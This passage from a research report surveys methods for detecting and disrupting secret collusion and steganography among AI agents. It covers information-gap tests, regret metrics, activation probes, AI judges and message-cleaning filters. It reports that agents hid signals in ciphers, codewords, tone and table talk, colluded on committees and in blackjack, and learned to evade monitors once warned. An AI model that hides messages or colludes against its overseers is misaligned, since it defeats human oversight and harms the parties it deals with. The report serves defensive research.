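In a third experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while planting a backdoor in a program. The receiver and monitor then had to find the secret input that triggered the backdoor. The gap between receiver and monitor grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for monitors based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, perhaps because the GPT-4.1 monitors processed language in the same way as the receiver. This fits the same-model advantage in the guessing game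 with ten images.

A weak monitor can create a false positive. If it gains less from a message only because it reasons badly, the gap will be positive even though nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing monitors of different strength and taking the gap more seriously if it persists with the strongest ones. They don't give a false-alarm rate, but an auditor could estimate one by measuring the gap for many messages from agents that had no secret to reveal.

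A false negative can occur if the receiver deliberately does badly on the test, if it acts on the information only after the test ends, or if the auditor picks the wrong task. In one experiment, a cipher that left numbers readable produced almost no gap when the task was to solve a mathematics problem, but a large gap when the task was to find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested.

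The gap can also be zero when the receiver gets information it shouldn't have but nobody hides it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and predict decisions from the summaries. The decisions in the training data depended on the applicant's nationality, but the model was penalised for mentioning it. The model wrote negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants. An untrained monitor noticed the tone and predicted the decisions with 88% accuracy, as well as the receiver did, so there was no positive gap. An auditor should therefore report I(receiver) as well as the gap. If a purchasing agent reveals its ceiling in plain English, the gap is near zero but the manufacturer still loses money.

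These experiments used ciphers, codewords and tone. In principle, the measure can detect perfectly secure steganography because it does not depend on how the message looks. However, none of the experiments tested such a scheme or collusion between two separate agents.

### Measuring who gains

An auditor who doesn't know what the agents are hiding can still look for its effect on the results. Colosseum, the framework by Nakamura and colleagues described earlier, does this for groups of agents with a common task. It calculates regret, the difference between the best result the group could have achieved and the one it did:

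regret = F(x*) − F(x)

Here x is the set of choices the agents made, x* is the best possible set, and F is the group's score. An agent's own regret is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If the others could each have earned 4 more points and each suspect only 1 more, the advantage is 3.

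Measuring only the group's regret can miss collusion. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour each other without lowering the overall result. When one of these agents controlled the shared supplies, the colluders did well and the group's regret stayed close to its normal level.

The main experiment compared unprompted runs with and without a private channel between two agents. The channel raised the coalition advantage for 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence, because even if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for at least 11 models about one time in three. The average rise across all 19 models was 0.31 points (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no real effect.

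The private channel changed the agents' conversations more clearly than their actions. An AI judge rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual rater did. The earlier finding that most models had some tendency to collude unprompted is therefore better supported by their conversations than by their actions.

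Nakamura and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times in each condition and found that advantage rose by an average of 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it already had a high score, so they treat the result as exploratory.

They don't state a false-alarm rate for judging a single group. An auditor could set one by running the task many times without a private channel and raising an alarm only when the advantage exceeds 99% of those results. The method also assumes the auditor knows which agents to suspect. Sixteen agents form 120 possible pairs, so testing every pair at a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about one false accusation on average even if nobody colluded.

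Colosseum also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. Two agents might do better just because they can discuss their plans more. Giving the comparison group an equally large extra channel that everyone can read would help separate the two effects.

### Looking for links across many runs

Two other auditors look for statistical links between what agents send and what happens later. On a procurement platform, for example, the phrasing of one supplier's bid should not predict which competitor wins the round. If it does over many rounds, the suppliers' agents may be coordinating.

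Audit the Whisper, a detector that Tailor described in 2025, uses mutual information to measure these links across repeated runs. According to Ghanem, it needs only the agents' visible behaviour, but its tests used agents without tools, and the hidden codes could change only within a fixed family. It may therefore do worse when agents can switch to a different kind of code or signal through their tool calls. Ghanem gives no measured error rates for it.

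Ghanem's own study, from August 2026, proposes a broader detector for agents that have tools and long-term memory and belong to different companies. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- links between an agent's output and later outcomes
- whether the results change when the auditor shuffles the agents' identities
- unusual word frequencies
- the timing of messages and actions
- the order and content of tool calls

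The auditor sets the detector's false-alarm rate by using it to score runs in which no agents are colluding. For a rate of 1%, the detector raises an alarm only when a new run scores higher than 99% of these innocent runs. This requires at least 99 innocent runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the innocent runs resemble the ones the auditor later checks.

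In the planned test, a second program repeatedly rewrites the colluders' code to lower the detector's score. Ghanem has not yet reported measurements, and the paper labels the figures in its results tables as illustrative placeholders. The 1% and 0.1% rates are therefore targets, and nobody knows how much collusion the detector would catch at those rates.

Ghanem expects the detector to weaken when colluders send very little, spread a message over several sessions, use many tools or choose between true statements. It should also weaken when the monitor sees only some of the messages. The paper supports part of this with a bound:

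detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the relative entropy between innocent and collusive behaviour, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If ε is 0.005, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of cases of collusion. If the monitor sees half of the messages and ε falls by half, the limit drops to about 4.5%.

The bound depends on what the monitor can observe, so better records can raise it. In the negotiation example, even if the messages look perfectly innocent, the record of ceilings and quotes adds about 0.035 nats per round. Over 160 rounds this adds up to about 5.7 nats, and the bound no longer limits the detection rate.

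### When innocent agents act alike

The main objection to all these tests is that agents may act alike without communicating. Two copies of a model may respond to the same news in the same way. The purchasing agent's ceiling and the sales agent's quote may both rise because steel has become more expensive. Shuffling the agents' identities can mislead too, because a supplier with lower costs should win more often than its competitors even without collusion.

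Careless analysis can also produce misleading evidence of coordination. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, examined the small public wiki where OpenAI agents had exchanged thousands of posts. The first analysis looked for pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours, and compared them with shuffled data to test whether different agents had made them more often than chance would predict. The result looked like strong evidence of coordination (p ≈ 0.0005). But the program had already discarded every pair made by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs counted as evidence of coordination and no shuffle could score higher.

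After correcting this and other errors, Murtuza found the opposite pattern. The two edits came from different agents in 88.55% of the 27,162 remaining pairs, significantly less than chance would predict. Agents often made several edits in a row to pages they were already working on. They were still cooperating, and 4,320 of the wiki's 13,692 edits contained language typical of passing on information. A test based only on timing could therefore have produced a false alarm before the correction and missed real cooperation after it.

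Several controls help to separate innocent similarity from a leak:

- **Random secrets.** If the auditor sets each ceiling at random, steel prices and other public information can't explain why the quotes match it. This is the strongest control, but it usually requires a test environment.
- **No messages.** The same agents do the same task with the same public information but can't communicate. If the quotes match the ceiling just as often, the messages aren't responsible.
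- **Matched rounds.** For records of real negotiations, the auditor can shuffle ceilings only between rounds with similar steel prices, order sizes and dates. This controls only for causes the auditor has thought to record.
- **A different receiver.** As in the tests of private codes, a lower score for another company's model suggests that similar training helps the original pair.

The last control doesn't rule out collusion between the original pair. Similar training can lead two agents to choose the same supplier independently, but it can also let one understand the other's hidden code without prior agreement. An auditor can distinguish these cases with random secrets, because the receiver can't work out a newly drawn ceiling from shared habits alone.

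The innocent runs should also resemble the suspicious ones as closely as possible. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), which studies detection from activations, the subject of the next section, includes agents that received the same instruction to collude but refused. A test that compared colluders only with agents that never received the instruction might detect the instruction instead of the collusion.

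If prices stay high when the agents can't exchange messages, the agents may be responding to the same costs, or they may have learned to avoid competing, as the Q-learning agents in the first section did. Even well-controlled message tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the agents' prices with those of agents trained to compete would help.

It can also be hard to tell whether agents intended to collude. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) examined agents that judged each other's work over ten rounds. An AI judge found written reasoning about colluding in only two of the 229 episodes that counted as collusion. In the other 227, the agents may have colluded deliberately without writing it down, or they may have judged the work badly.

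## Looking for collusion inside the models

A purchasing agent that signals its price ceiling through harmless-looking remarks has to work out what to write, and the sales agent has to work out what the remarks mean. Traces of this work may appear in the models' activations, the intermediate values they compute. An auditor who can record activations can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the activations of colluding agents. A probe might detect agents whose text passes every other test, since it doesn't rely on the messages looking unusual.

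### Training a probe

In the latest version of *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) present HELIOS, a framework that scores each agent with a probe and then combines the scores. They trained their probes on simulated committee discussions in which two of the four agents had secret instructions to collude. For each agent, they recorded the activations at the end of its public messages, averaged them over three rounds and labelled the result "colluder" or "honest". The 36 discussions they kept for training supplied 72 examples of each label.

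They rescaled each activation to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard method called logistic regression then found the weights that best separated colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its rescaled activations z:

s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

If a model had only two activations and the probe gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, has 5,120 activations per layer for each token. With so many weights and only 144 examples, a probe can separate its training examples by chance, so only its performance on new discussions is informative. Rose and colleagues therefore tested each probe on subject areas left out of its training. They also trained a probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should.

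### Combining the agents' scores

Suppose the purchasing agent scores 2.5, the sales agent 1.9 and a third agent, which arranges shipping, 0.1. Honest agents' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the auditor checks each agent separately, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per agent, 63% of honest groups of 100 agents will trigger at least one alarm. Separate checks also miss the extra evidence from two fairly high scores in the same group. Combining scores would use that evidence, but the auditor doesn't know which ones to combine. Three agents have four possible combinations of two or more, and twenty agents have more than a million.

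The generalised likelihood-ratio statistic handles this by trying every group:

Λ = max p(s | group G colludes, θ) / max p(s | nobody colludes, θ₀)

Here s is the list of scores, and θ and θ₀ are unknown quantities, such as how much collusion raises a score. The numerator is the probability of the scores under the best-fitting collusive explanation, and the denominator is their probability under the best-fitting innocent one.

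Rose and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which collusion raises each colluder's average score by the same unknown amount, and the honest average is also unknown. For n agents and a suspected group of k, the statistic becomes

ln Λ = k(n − k)D² / (2nσ²)

where σ is the standard deviation and D is the group's average score minus everyone else's. If D is negative, Λ is 1. For any given size, the most suspicious group is always the k agents with the highest scores, so a computer doesn't have to check a million groups individually.

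With three agents, the group must be a pair, because if all three colluded there would be nobody to compare them with.

| Suspected pair | Pair's average | Other agent's score | D | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and sales | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Purchasing and shipping | 1.3 | 1.9 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Sales and shipping | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

For the first pair, ln Λ = 2 × 1 × 2.1² / (2 × 3) = 1.47, so Λ is 4.3. This is not yet strong evidence, because the statistic is always taken from the most suspicious pair, and three honest agents would produce a value of 4.3 or more about 13% of the time. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor needs a threshold of about 40, which requires a D of 3.3.

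In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested an equivalent statistic on committees of three to eight agents without specifying the number of colluders. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 70% to 91% of attempts by groups of two to seven and identified the colluders almost perfectly. However, the probe behind these results mostly detected which agents had been instructed to collude, a problem discussed below.

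### Why no statistic is known to be best

If the auditor knew exactly which agents might collude and how much collusion would raise their scores, a likelihood ratio test would detect as much collusion as possible at any chosen false-alarm rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). But the best test for one group of agents and one increase in scores may be poor for another. Nobody has found a test that is best in every case, and Rose and colleagues think none is likely to exist.

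In a hypothetical group of 16 agents, scores average 0 when the agents are honest. The auditor can raise an alarm when either the highest score or the average of all 16 is unusually high. The table shows the share of collusion each test would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Effect of collusion | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one agent's score by 4 | 78% | 9% |
| Raises eight agents' scores by 1 | 10% | 37% |

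The tests also depend on different assumptions. In the example with three agents, a highest score of 2.5 would occur in under 2% of innocent groups if the honest average were known to be 0. That makes the group look more suspicious than comparing pairs did. But if a new task raised every honest agent's score by 2, testing the highest score would cause many false alarms, while the differences between agents would stay the same.

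HELIOS therefore includes five methods. Peak Suspicion uses the highest score, and Deception Split calculates D assuming that two of the four agents are colluding. The Asymmetry Probe trains a classifier on four summaries of the scores, such as their range. Sorted Concatenation trains one on all the agents' activations, sorted by the agents' scores. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

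### Accumulating evidence over time

A weak signal may become clear over many rounds, but an auditor who tests after every round at a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly accuse 63% of innocent groups within 100 independent rounds. HELIOS describes a way to avoid this that works like a series of bets against the agents' innocence. The auditor starts with a stake W of 1 and multiplies it each round by a factor e, which must average no more than 1 when the agents are honest:

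Wₜ = eₜ × Wₜ₋₁

The stake can't grow on average while the agents are honest. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to at most α, no matter how many rounds there are. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 1%, the auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100.

The factor can come from each round's p-value, the chance that an innocent group would look at least as suspicious:

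e = (1 − p + p ln p) / [p (ln p)²]

A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the stake by 0.64, a p-value of 0.13 by 1.12, and a p-value of 0.01 by 4.45. If the three agents produced the same scores every round, the alarm would go off after about 40 rounds. With a p-value of 0.01 every round, it would go off after four. The method usually needs more data than a test with a fixed number of rounds. Its guarantee fails if the p-values are wrong, for example because honest agents score higher on a new task. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested it on collusion.

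Mohsin and Rahman tested a simpler alarm for discussions that always last four rounds. They set the threshold so that about 1% of honest discussions would trigger the alarm at some point during the four rounds. The alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts, and its false-alarm rate was 0.8%. It usually went off in the round when the colluders received their instructions.

### NARCBench

To test whether probes work in unfamiliar settings, Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench. Its training set has 50 committee scenarios in 17 domains, including medicine, finance and the military. In one, a hospital committee must choose which of two patients receives a liver. The hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and two of the four agents have secret instructions to support that patient. They plan in a private channel, discuss the case with the others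 for three rounds, then vote. The researchers ran every scenario with and without collusion. They discarded 14 of the 50 collusion runs because the two colluding agents did not both vote as instructed or showed no sign of coordinating.

The second part has six kinds of task with different structures: reviewing code, recommending stocks, releasing software, writing a knowledge base, preparing a literature review and reporting news. In the code reviews, for example, one agent submits a program with a security flaw and its partner comments only on style. Each kind has six versions, again with and without collusion, which makes 72 runs.

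The third part is a four-player blackjack game. One player counts cards to track when the remaining deck favours the players, and signals the count to a partner through table talk. The partner then raises or lowers its bets. The pair invents a new code in private before each of the 20 collusive games, so a detector can't succeed by memorising particular signal words. In one game, complaining about the weather meant that the count was negative.

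The partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the count, while the other players' correlations were close to zero. In individual games the partner's correlation ranged from −0.88 to 0.95, so some pairs tried to collude but did it badly. A behavioural test could miss those attempts, but a probe might still detect them.

### How well the probes worked

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on the committee discussions and applied them unchanged to the other two parts. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst of the five methods for each model.

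| Model | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst | Other tasks, best | Other tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

On every model, at least one method separated collusive from honest blackjack games almost perfectly, but the best method varied between models. Activation Alignment was the best for GPT-OSS and the worst for DeepSeek. An auditor has to choose a method before knowing which agents are colluding, so these top scores are somewhat optimistic. Staging collusion between copies of the agents under investigation would help the auditor choose.

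Results on the other tasks varied widely. With Qwen3, Peak Suspicion scored 1.00 on code review but 0.32 on releasing software. GPT-OSS produced usable collusion on only three of the six kinds of task. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen3 agents on these tasks, two to four of them colluding, the best method scored between 0.64 and 0.74, though it still scored 1.00 on blackjack.

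A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. For Llama on the six kinds of task, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a larger gap for a probe that detects falsification by single agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 57% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 19% at 1%.

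In blackjack, Activation Alignment detected every collusive Llama game without a false alarm. However, there were only 20 honest games, and a detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest games on average would have a 12% chance of flagging none of them.

### AI judges at the blackjack table

Rose and colleagues also had AI judges read the table talk. The next table shows how many of 20 collusive games each judge flagged, then how many of 20 honest games.

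| Information given to the judge | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A general request to look for anything suspicious | 1 / 0 | 20 / 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 3 / 0 | 19 / 9 |
| The description and examples of card-counting games | 2 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Examples of collusion in committees | 1 / 0 | 11 / 0 |

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes Cullen as saying that Claude Sonnet 5 "did not produce useful results" as a judge. That describes its result in the first row, where it flagged every game. But when given a description of the threat and examples of similar games, it made no mistakes, so the table talk contained enough evidence to identify the colluders.

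An auditor rarely has examples of the exact scheme to look for. The last row is the fairest comparison with the probes, because those judges also had only examples from committees. With only those examples, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 55% of collusive games. Using a judge and a probe together would make sense, since either might catch collusion that the other misses.

### Whether probes detect collusion or instructions

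In NARCBench, every colluder had secret instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instructions, without detecting whether the agent followed them. Rose and colleagues tried to limit this by varying the wording and giving all agents identical prompts for the final vote. But the colluders' instructions were still in their system prompts, the background text a model processes before it responds.

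Mohsin and Rahman tested this possibility with agents that received the instructions but refused to collude. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Adding refusers to the training data as innocent examples raised the AUROC to 1.00, but it fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the agents' input and scored the same public messages again. Some of the drop may be because the probe was not trained on this kind of input, but most of the original signal evidently came from the instructions.

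The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) has the same weakness. It averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent that differs too much from the average. In Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction, it flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents told to coordinate honestly.

Mohsin and Rahman then gave agents identical instructions, let them decide whether to collude, and trained a probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. The probe scored 0.98 on new scenarios. It scored 0.73 on the earlier comparison between colluders and refusers after the researchers removed the instructions, so activations do contain some information about the decision itself. The best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

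They also trained some agents to pursue a collusive goal without instructions in their prompts. The probe that had mainly detected instructions still distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold set on the earlier data, it wrongly flagged 21% of the honestly trained groups. The probe may be detecting an active goal or some other trace of the training.

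A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, because a company can read the instructions it gave its own agents but may not know that an attacker has slipped others into a document. An alarm would justify checking everything the agent had read, though it would not prove that the agent had agreed to collude.

### Reading the hidden signal

Sometimes an auditor can also look for the secret itself in the activations. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) does this for the blackjack game with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using a technique that converts a model's activations into a list of words it is disposed to say. Words associated with the true count appeared in the receiver's activations at the end of the sender's message in 41% to 62% of hands, depending on the count. When the same player had honest instructions, words associated with any particular count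 appeared in at most 10% of hands. The researchers chose these words from the same games, which probably makes the difference look larger than it is.

The researchers found stronger evidence by swapping the activation patterns for "hot" (the code for a high count) and "negative". The receiver then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2% before the swap. Swapping the patterns for random pairs of words had almost no such effect. The receiver's instructions never changed, so its activations must have contained information about the signal as well as about its role.

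Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for ideas that two agents' activations share with each other more than with the rest of the group. On blackjack, its average AUROC across four models rose from 0.88 after one round to 0.99 after seven. On the six other kinds of task, it scored 0.52, close to chance, because agents with different jobs share ideas for reasons other than collusion. The detector also requires the agents to run the same model.

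Probes can also detect that a model has been trained in steganography. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* compares models before and after they are trained to hide data, and reports that the training leaves detectable traces in the models' activations. The comparison requires a copy of the original model.

### Collusion without instructions

Probes trained on instructed collusion may miss collusion that agents develop on their own. Rose and colleagues tested them on the agents from the previous section, which judged each other's work and almost never wrote about colluding. A software fault cut these agents' messages short, so they couldn't check the work properly, but they sometimes accepted it anyway. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, Activation Alignment reached 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing.

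Mohsin and Rahman used other recordings from the same environment, in which agents discussed their collusion openly. Their probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89. A company that replaced its text monitor with a probe could therefore miss collusion that is stated openly in the text.

Rose and colleagues also recreated part of the Hugging Face incident, leaving a request for help on a shared message board. Only four agents posted a solution in 1,152 runs. The methods scored between 0.55 and 0.74, but four cases are too few to draw conclusions from.

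### Agents that know about the probe

According to Rose and colleagues, Das and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on the committee discussions still ranked colluders above honest agents when the colluders knew about the monitoring, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. This can happen when all the scores fall together. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and honest agents average 0 while colluders average 4. With an alarm threshold of 2.33, the probe catches 95% of colluders. If telling the agents about the monitoring lowers every score by 2, the probe catches only 37%, even though the AUROC is unchanged.

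Mohsin and Rahman saw a similar pattern. Their detector caught 87% of collusion attempts normally, 71% when they told the agents about the monitoring, and 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. An auditor should therefore set the threshold using honest agents that have received the same warning. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to defeat a probe, which could be much harder to catch.

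### Who can use a probe, and on what

Probes require access to a model's activations. As Oxford Engineering notes, developers have this access for their own models, and so does anyone running a model with openly available weights. The manufacturer might be able to probe its purchasing agent but not the supplier's sales agent, so it couldn't compare the two agents' scores. If both companies used the same provider's model, the provider could compare them.

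The agents in all these collusion tests exchanged text. No published test appears to have used a collusion probe on agents that exchange images or audio, so it is unknown whether a probe trained on conversations would recognise an agent that hides a message in a picture or a voice. It might, if the activations reflect a general intention to collude. But if separate software draws the image or generates the speech, the language model's activations may contain no trace of the altered pixels or sound. The receiver might also use a tool to extract the message, in which case its activations would contain no sign of the message until it read the result.

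Researchers could begin to answer this by changing the blackjack game so that the counter signals through the colours of a chart or the stress on a spoken word. To separate the signal from the instructions, they should include players that receive the same instructions but refuse to signal. They should also record the activations of any model that produces the image or speech, because a probe on the language model alone might miss the place where the message is added.

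## Cleaning and limiting what agents send each other

A company can make secret collusion harder without detecting it. It can alter every message between agents in a way that preserves the visible content but probably destroys any hidden message. This can disrupt even a perfectly secure hiding scheme, because the receiver usually needs the message to arrive undamaged. In the earlier example, the manufacturer would clean every chart, sentence and recording from its purchasing agent before the supplier's sales agent received it.

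### A filter for outgoing messages

One example is the filter that Metere described in May 2026. Metere works for Enclawed, which develops the software, and all the test results come from Enclawed's own version.

Text passes through the filter's stages in a fixed order:

1. The filter puts characters and JSON fields into a standard form.
2. It blocks passwords and other values that the company has marked as sensitive.
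3. It estimates how many hidden bits the message could carry, and flags messages that repeat an earlier one with only cosmetic changes.
4. It removes extra spaces and punctuation, and replaces synonyms, contractions and passive sentences with one standard version. Alternatively, a language model can rewrite the whole message.
5. It limits how often and how much the agent can send.

Any stage can pass the message on, rewrite it, delay it or block it. If an active stage crashes, the filter blocks the message. If the language model is unavailable, however, the text goes through without the rewrite, so an auditor should check the log for such cases.

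The estimate in the third step counts against a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. Suppose a supplier's budget holds at most 300 bits and refills by 10 bits an hour. A 40-character base64 string can carry up to 240 bits, so the filter would let one through and then hold or block another for the next 18 hours. The scanner is designed to overestimate, so harmless attachments use up the budget too. A signal in ordinary wording would probably use little of it, because the scanner mainly looks for dense, random-looking text. The company should also give destinations with the same owner a joint budget, or the owner could collect a little hidden data through each.

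Metere tested the filter with fifteen programs that hide messages. With every stage active, fourteen of the channels had a residual capacity of zero, by the mutual-information measure described earlier. The filter could limit the remaining channel, the average brightness of an image, but could not eliminate it.

The weaker default settings closed the channels that used invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order, but messages hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms and base64 still got through in full. The filter flagged all of these messages without changing them, so that a company could first see which legitimate messages the stricter stages would damage.

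These results show that the filter works against methods its designer knew about. Metere wrote both the filter and the hiding programs, and ran only 20 trials of each in the main text test. The part that standardises synonyms covers only those in its rules, and Metere did not measure how well the language model meant to cover the rest works. The text stages also don't process message metadata or interactive elements such as forms, which need their own filters.

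### Cleaning text

Standardising characters takes little computation and has little effect on most English text. It would damage the Persian text, emoji and Russian names that need the affected characters, although Metere calls it lossless, so the company should set different rules for each language its agents use. Sorting JSON fields is usually harmless, but it can invalidate a digital signature on the original text.

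Paraphrasing removes many signals hidden in word choice and sentence structure. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained models to encode steps of their reasoning in text and tested paraphrasing as a defence. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best codes to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 14,000 words, but the purchasing agent's 2-bit price signal would fit in about 110. A related post with the same title proposes having a trusted, less capable model paraphrase a stronger model's output before other copies of the stronger model see it.

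Mathew and colleagues found in 2024 that hidden signalling could still emerge with a paraphraser between the agents. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains why paraphrasing during training can help or backfire. If a model's language drifts too far from normal, the paraphraser may garble it and hurt the model's performance, which discourages the drift. But the model may instead learn a code that survives that paraphraser. One possible response is to switch to a very different paraphraser after deployment, in the hope that the code won't survive the new one.

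Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers against six codes in 2026. They again used loan applications, but trained the models to indicate the applicant's nationality in a set code and to make each decision from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality fully determined the correct decision, while the applicants' finances alone predicted it about 70% of the time. The light paraphraser was told to keep every detail. The heavy one was also told to change the formatting, wording and sentence structure. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

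| What carried the signal | Original | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented concerns | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

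The light paraphraser fully removed only one code. The heavy one disrupted all four codes that used formatting or wording, but barely affected the two that used meaning. A better paraphraser wouldn't solve this, because keeping the meaning of a text also keeps any signal in the meaning. The receiver may still get some information at 38% accuracy. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a receiver that learned it was usually wrong could reverse its answers.

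Heavy paraphrasing also damaged 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for light paraphrasing. It turned "$11,457" into "more than $11,000", and in one case changed annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the number. Errors like these would be unacceptable in a purchase order. The company could keep quantities, prices and dates in separate fields, check them against its own records, and paraphrase only the surrounding text.

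Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to make messages as useful to a monitor without the code as to the intended receiver, while keeping the receiver's answers the same. On their coin-tracking task with codewords, the paraphraser almost eliminated this gap in usefulness by making the hidden information readable to the monitor. To train such a paraphraser, an auditor needs a receiver that can decode the messages, which may be hard to get for another company's agents.

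Rewriting with a language model adds delay and cost, and removes deliberate choices of tone, as in a polite but firm refusal. The text may also contain instructions that mislead the rewriting model. Metere's filter uses a fixed prompt to instruct the model to treat the text only as data, but Metere acknowledges that this may not stop every such attack.

### Cleaning images

Metere's filter rounds each colour value to the nearest of 64 evenly spaced levels. The values 100, 101, 102 and 103 all become 101, so the receiver can't tell which one the sender used, and any message in their last two binary digits is lost. The next value, 104, becomes 105, so Metere is slightly wrong to state that any two values 2 apart become the same.

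The next table shows how well a receiver could read hidden bits after rounding to different numbers of levels. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Levels per colour | Bits in the last digit | Bits in the second-last digit | Largest change to a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 1 |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 1 |
| 64 | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 |
| 16 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 8 |

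People are unlikely to notice the rounding in a photograph or chart at 64 levels, but at 16, smooth areas break into visible bands and nearby shades on a heat map may become identical. A sender could still hide messages in changes large enough to survive rounding to 64 levels. The image detectors described earlier should find these larger changes more easily, provided that the company scans the original image before rounding it.

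The filter can't fully remove a signal hidden in average brightness without making every image equally bright, so it adjusts each image to one of eight brightness levels. This limits the channel to 3 bits per image, which is still enough for the price signal. Using only two levels lowers the limit to 1 bit, but the filter may then have to make some images noticeably lighter or darker.

The filter sorts images by a cryptographic fingerprint of their contents to remove any signal hidden in their order. Metere reports that this reduces the information that the order of four images can carry from about 4.6 bits to zero. However, a sender that makes the images can influence their fingerprints, and therefore their order, so a random order would be safer. Either method would scramble images whose order matters, such as the pages of a report, so the company needs to exempt them.

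Resizing and recompressing images take little compute and destroy many simple hidden messages, but signals in a shared autoencoder can survive both, as the section on images showed. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* reports that such treatments often fail against newer hiding methods or visibly damage the image. Shrinking a chart can make its labels unreadable, and JPEG compression can blur its lines.

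Frants and Agaian instead partly regenerate each image. Their program adds noise, makes another small change meant to disrupt decoding, and then removes the noise with an image-generation model. It adjusts the three colour values of each pixel together to avoid odd tints. Against Pulsar, which hides data in an image as a model generates it, this reduced successful decoding to nearly zero with little visible change. The company doesn't need to know the agents' hiding method or key. Regeneration takes more computing than rounding. It might also alter small details, so a company should check that it leaves digits and labels unchanged before using it on invoices or charts.

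Regenerating an image does not remove a signal carried by what the image visibly shows. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) gives the example of a box placed at the north, east, south or west of an image, which can carry 2 bits. Because regeneration leaves the box in place, the paper presents a program that erases it and redraws it elsewhere. This works only if an object's position has no legitimate meaning. Moving a bar in a chart or a part in an engineering drawing could make the image wrong.

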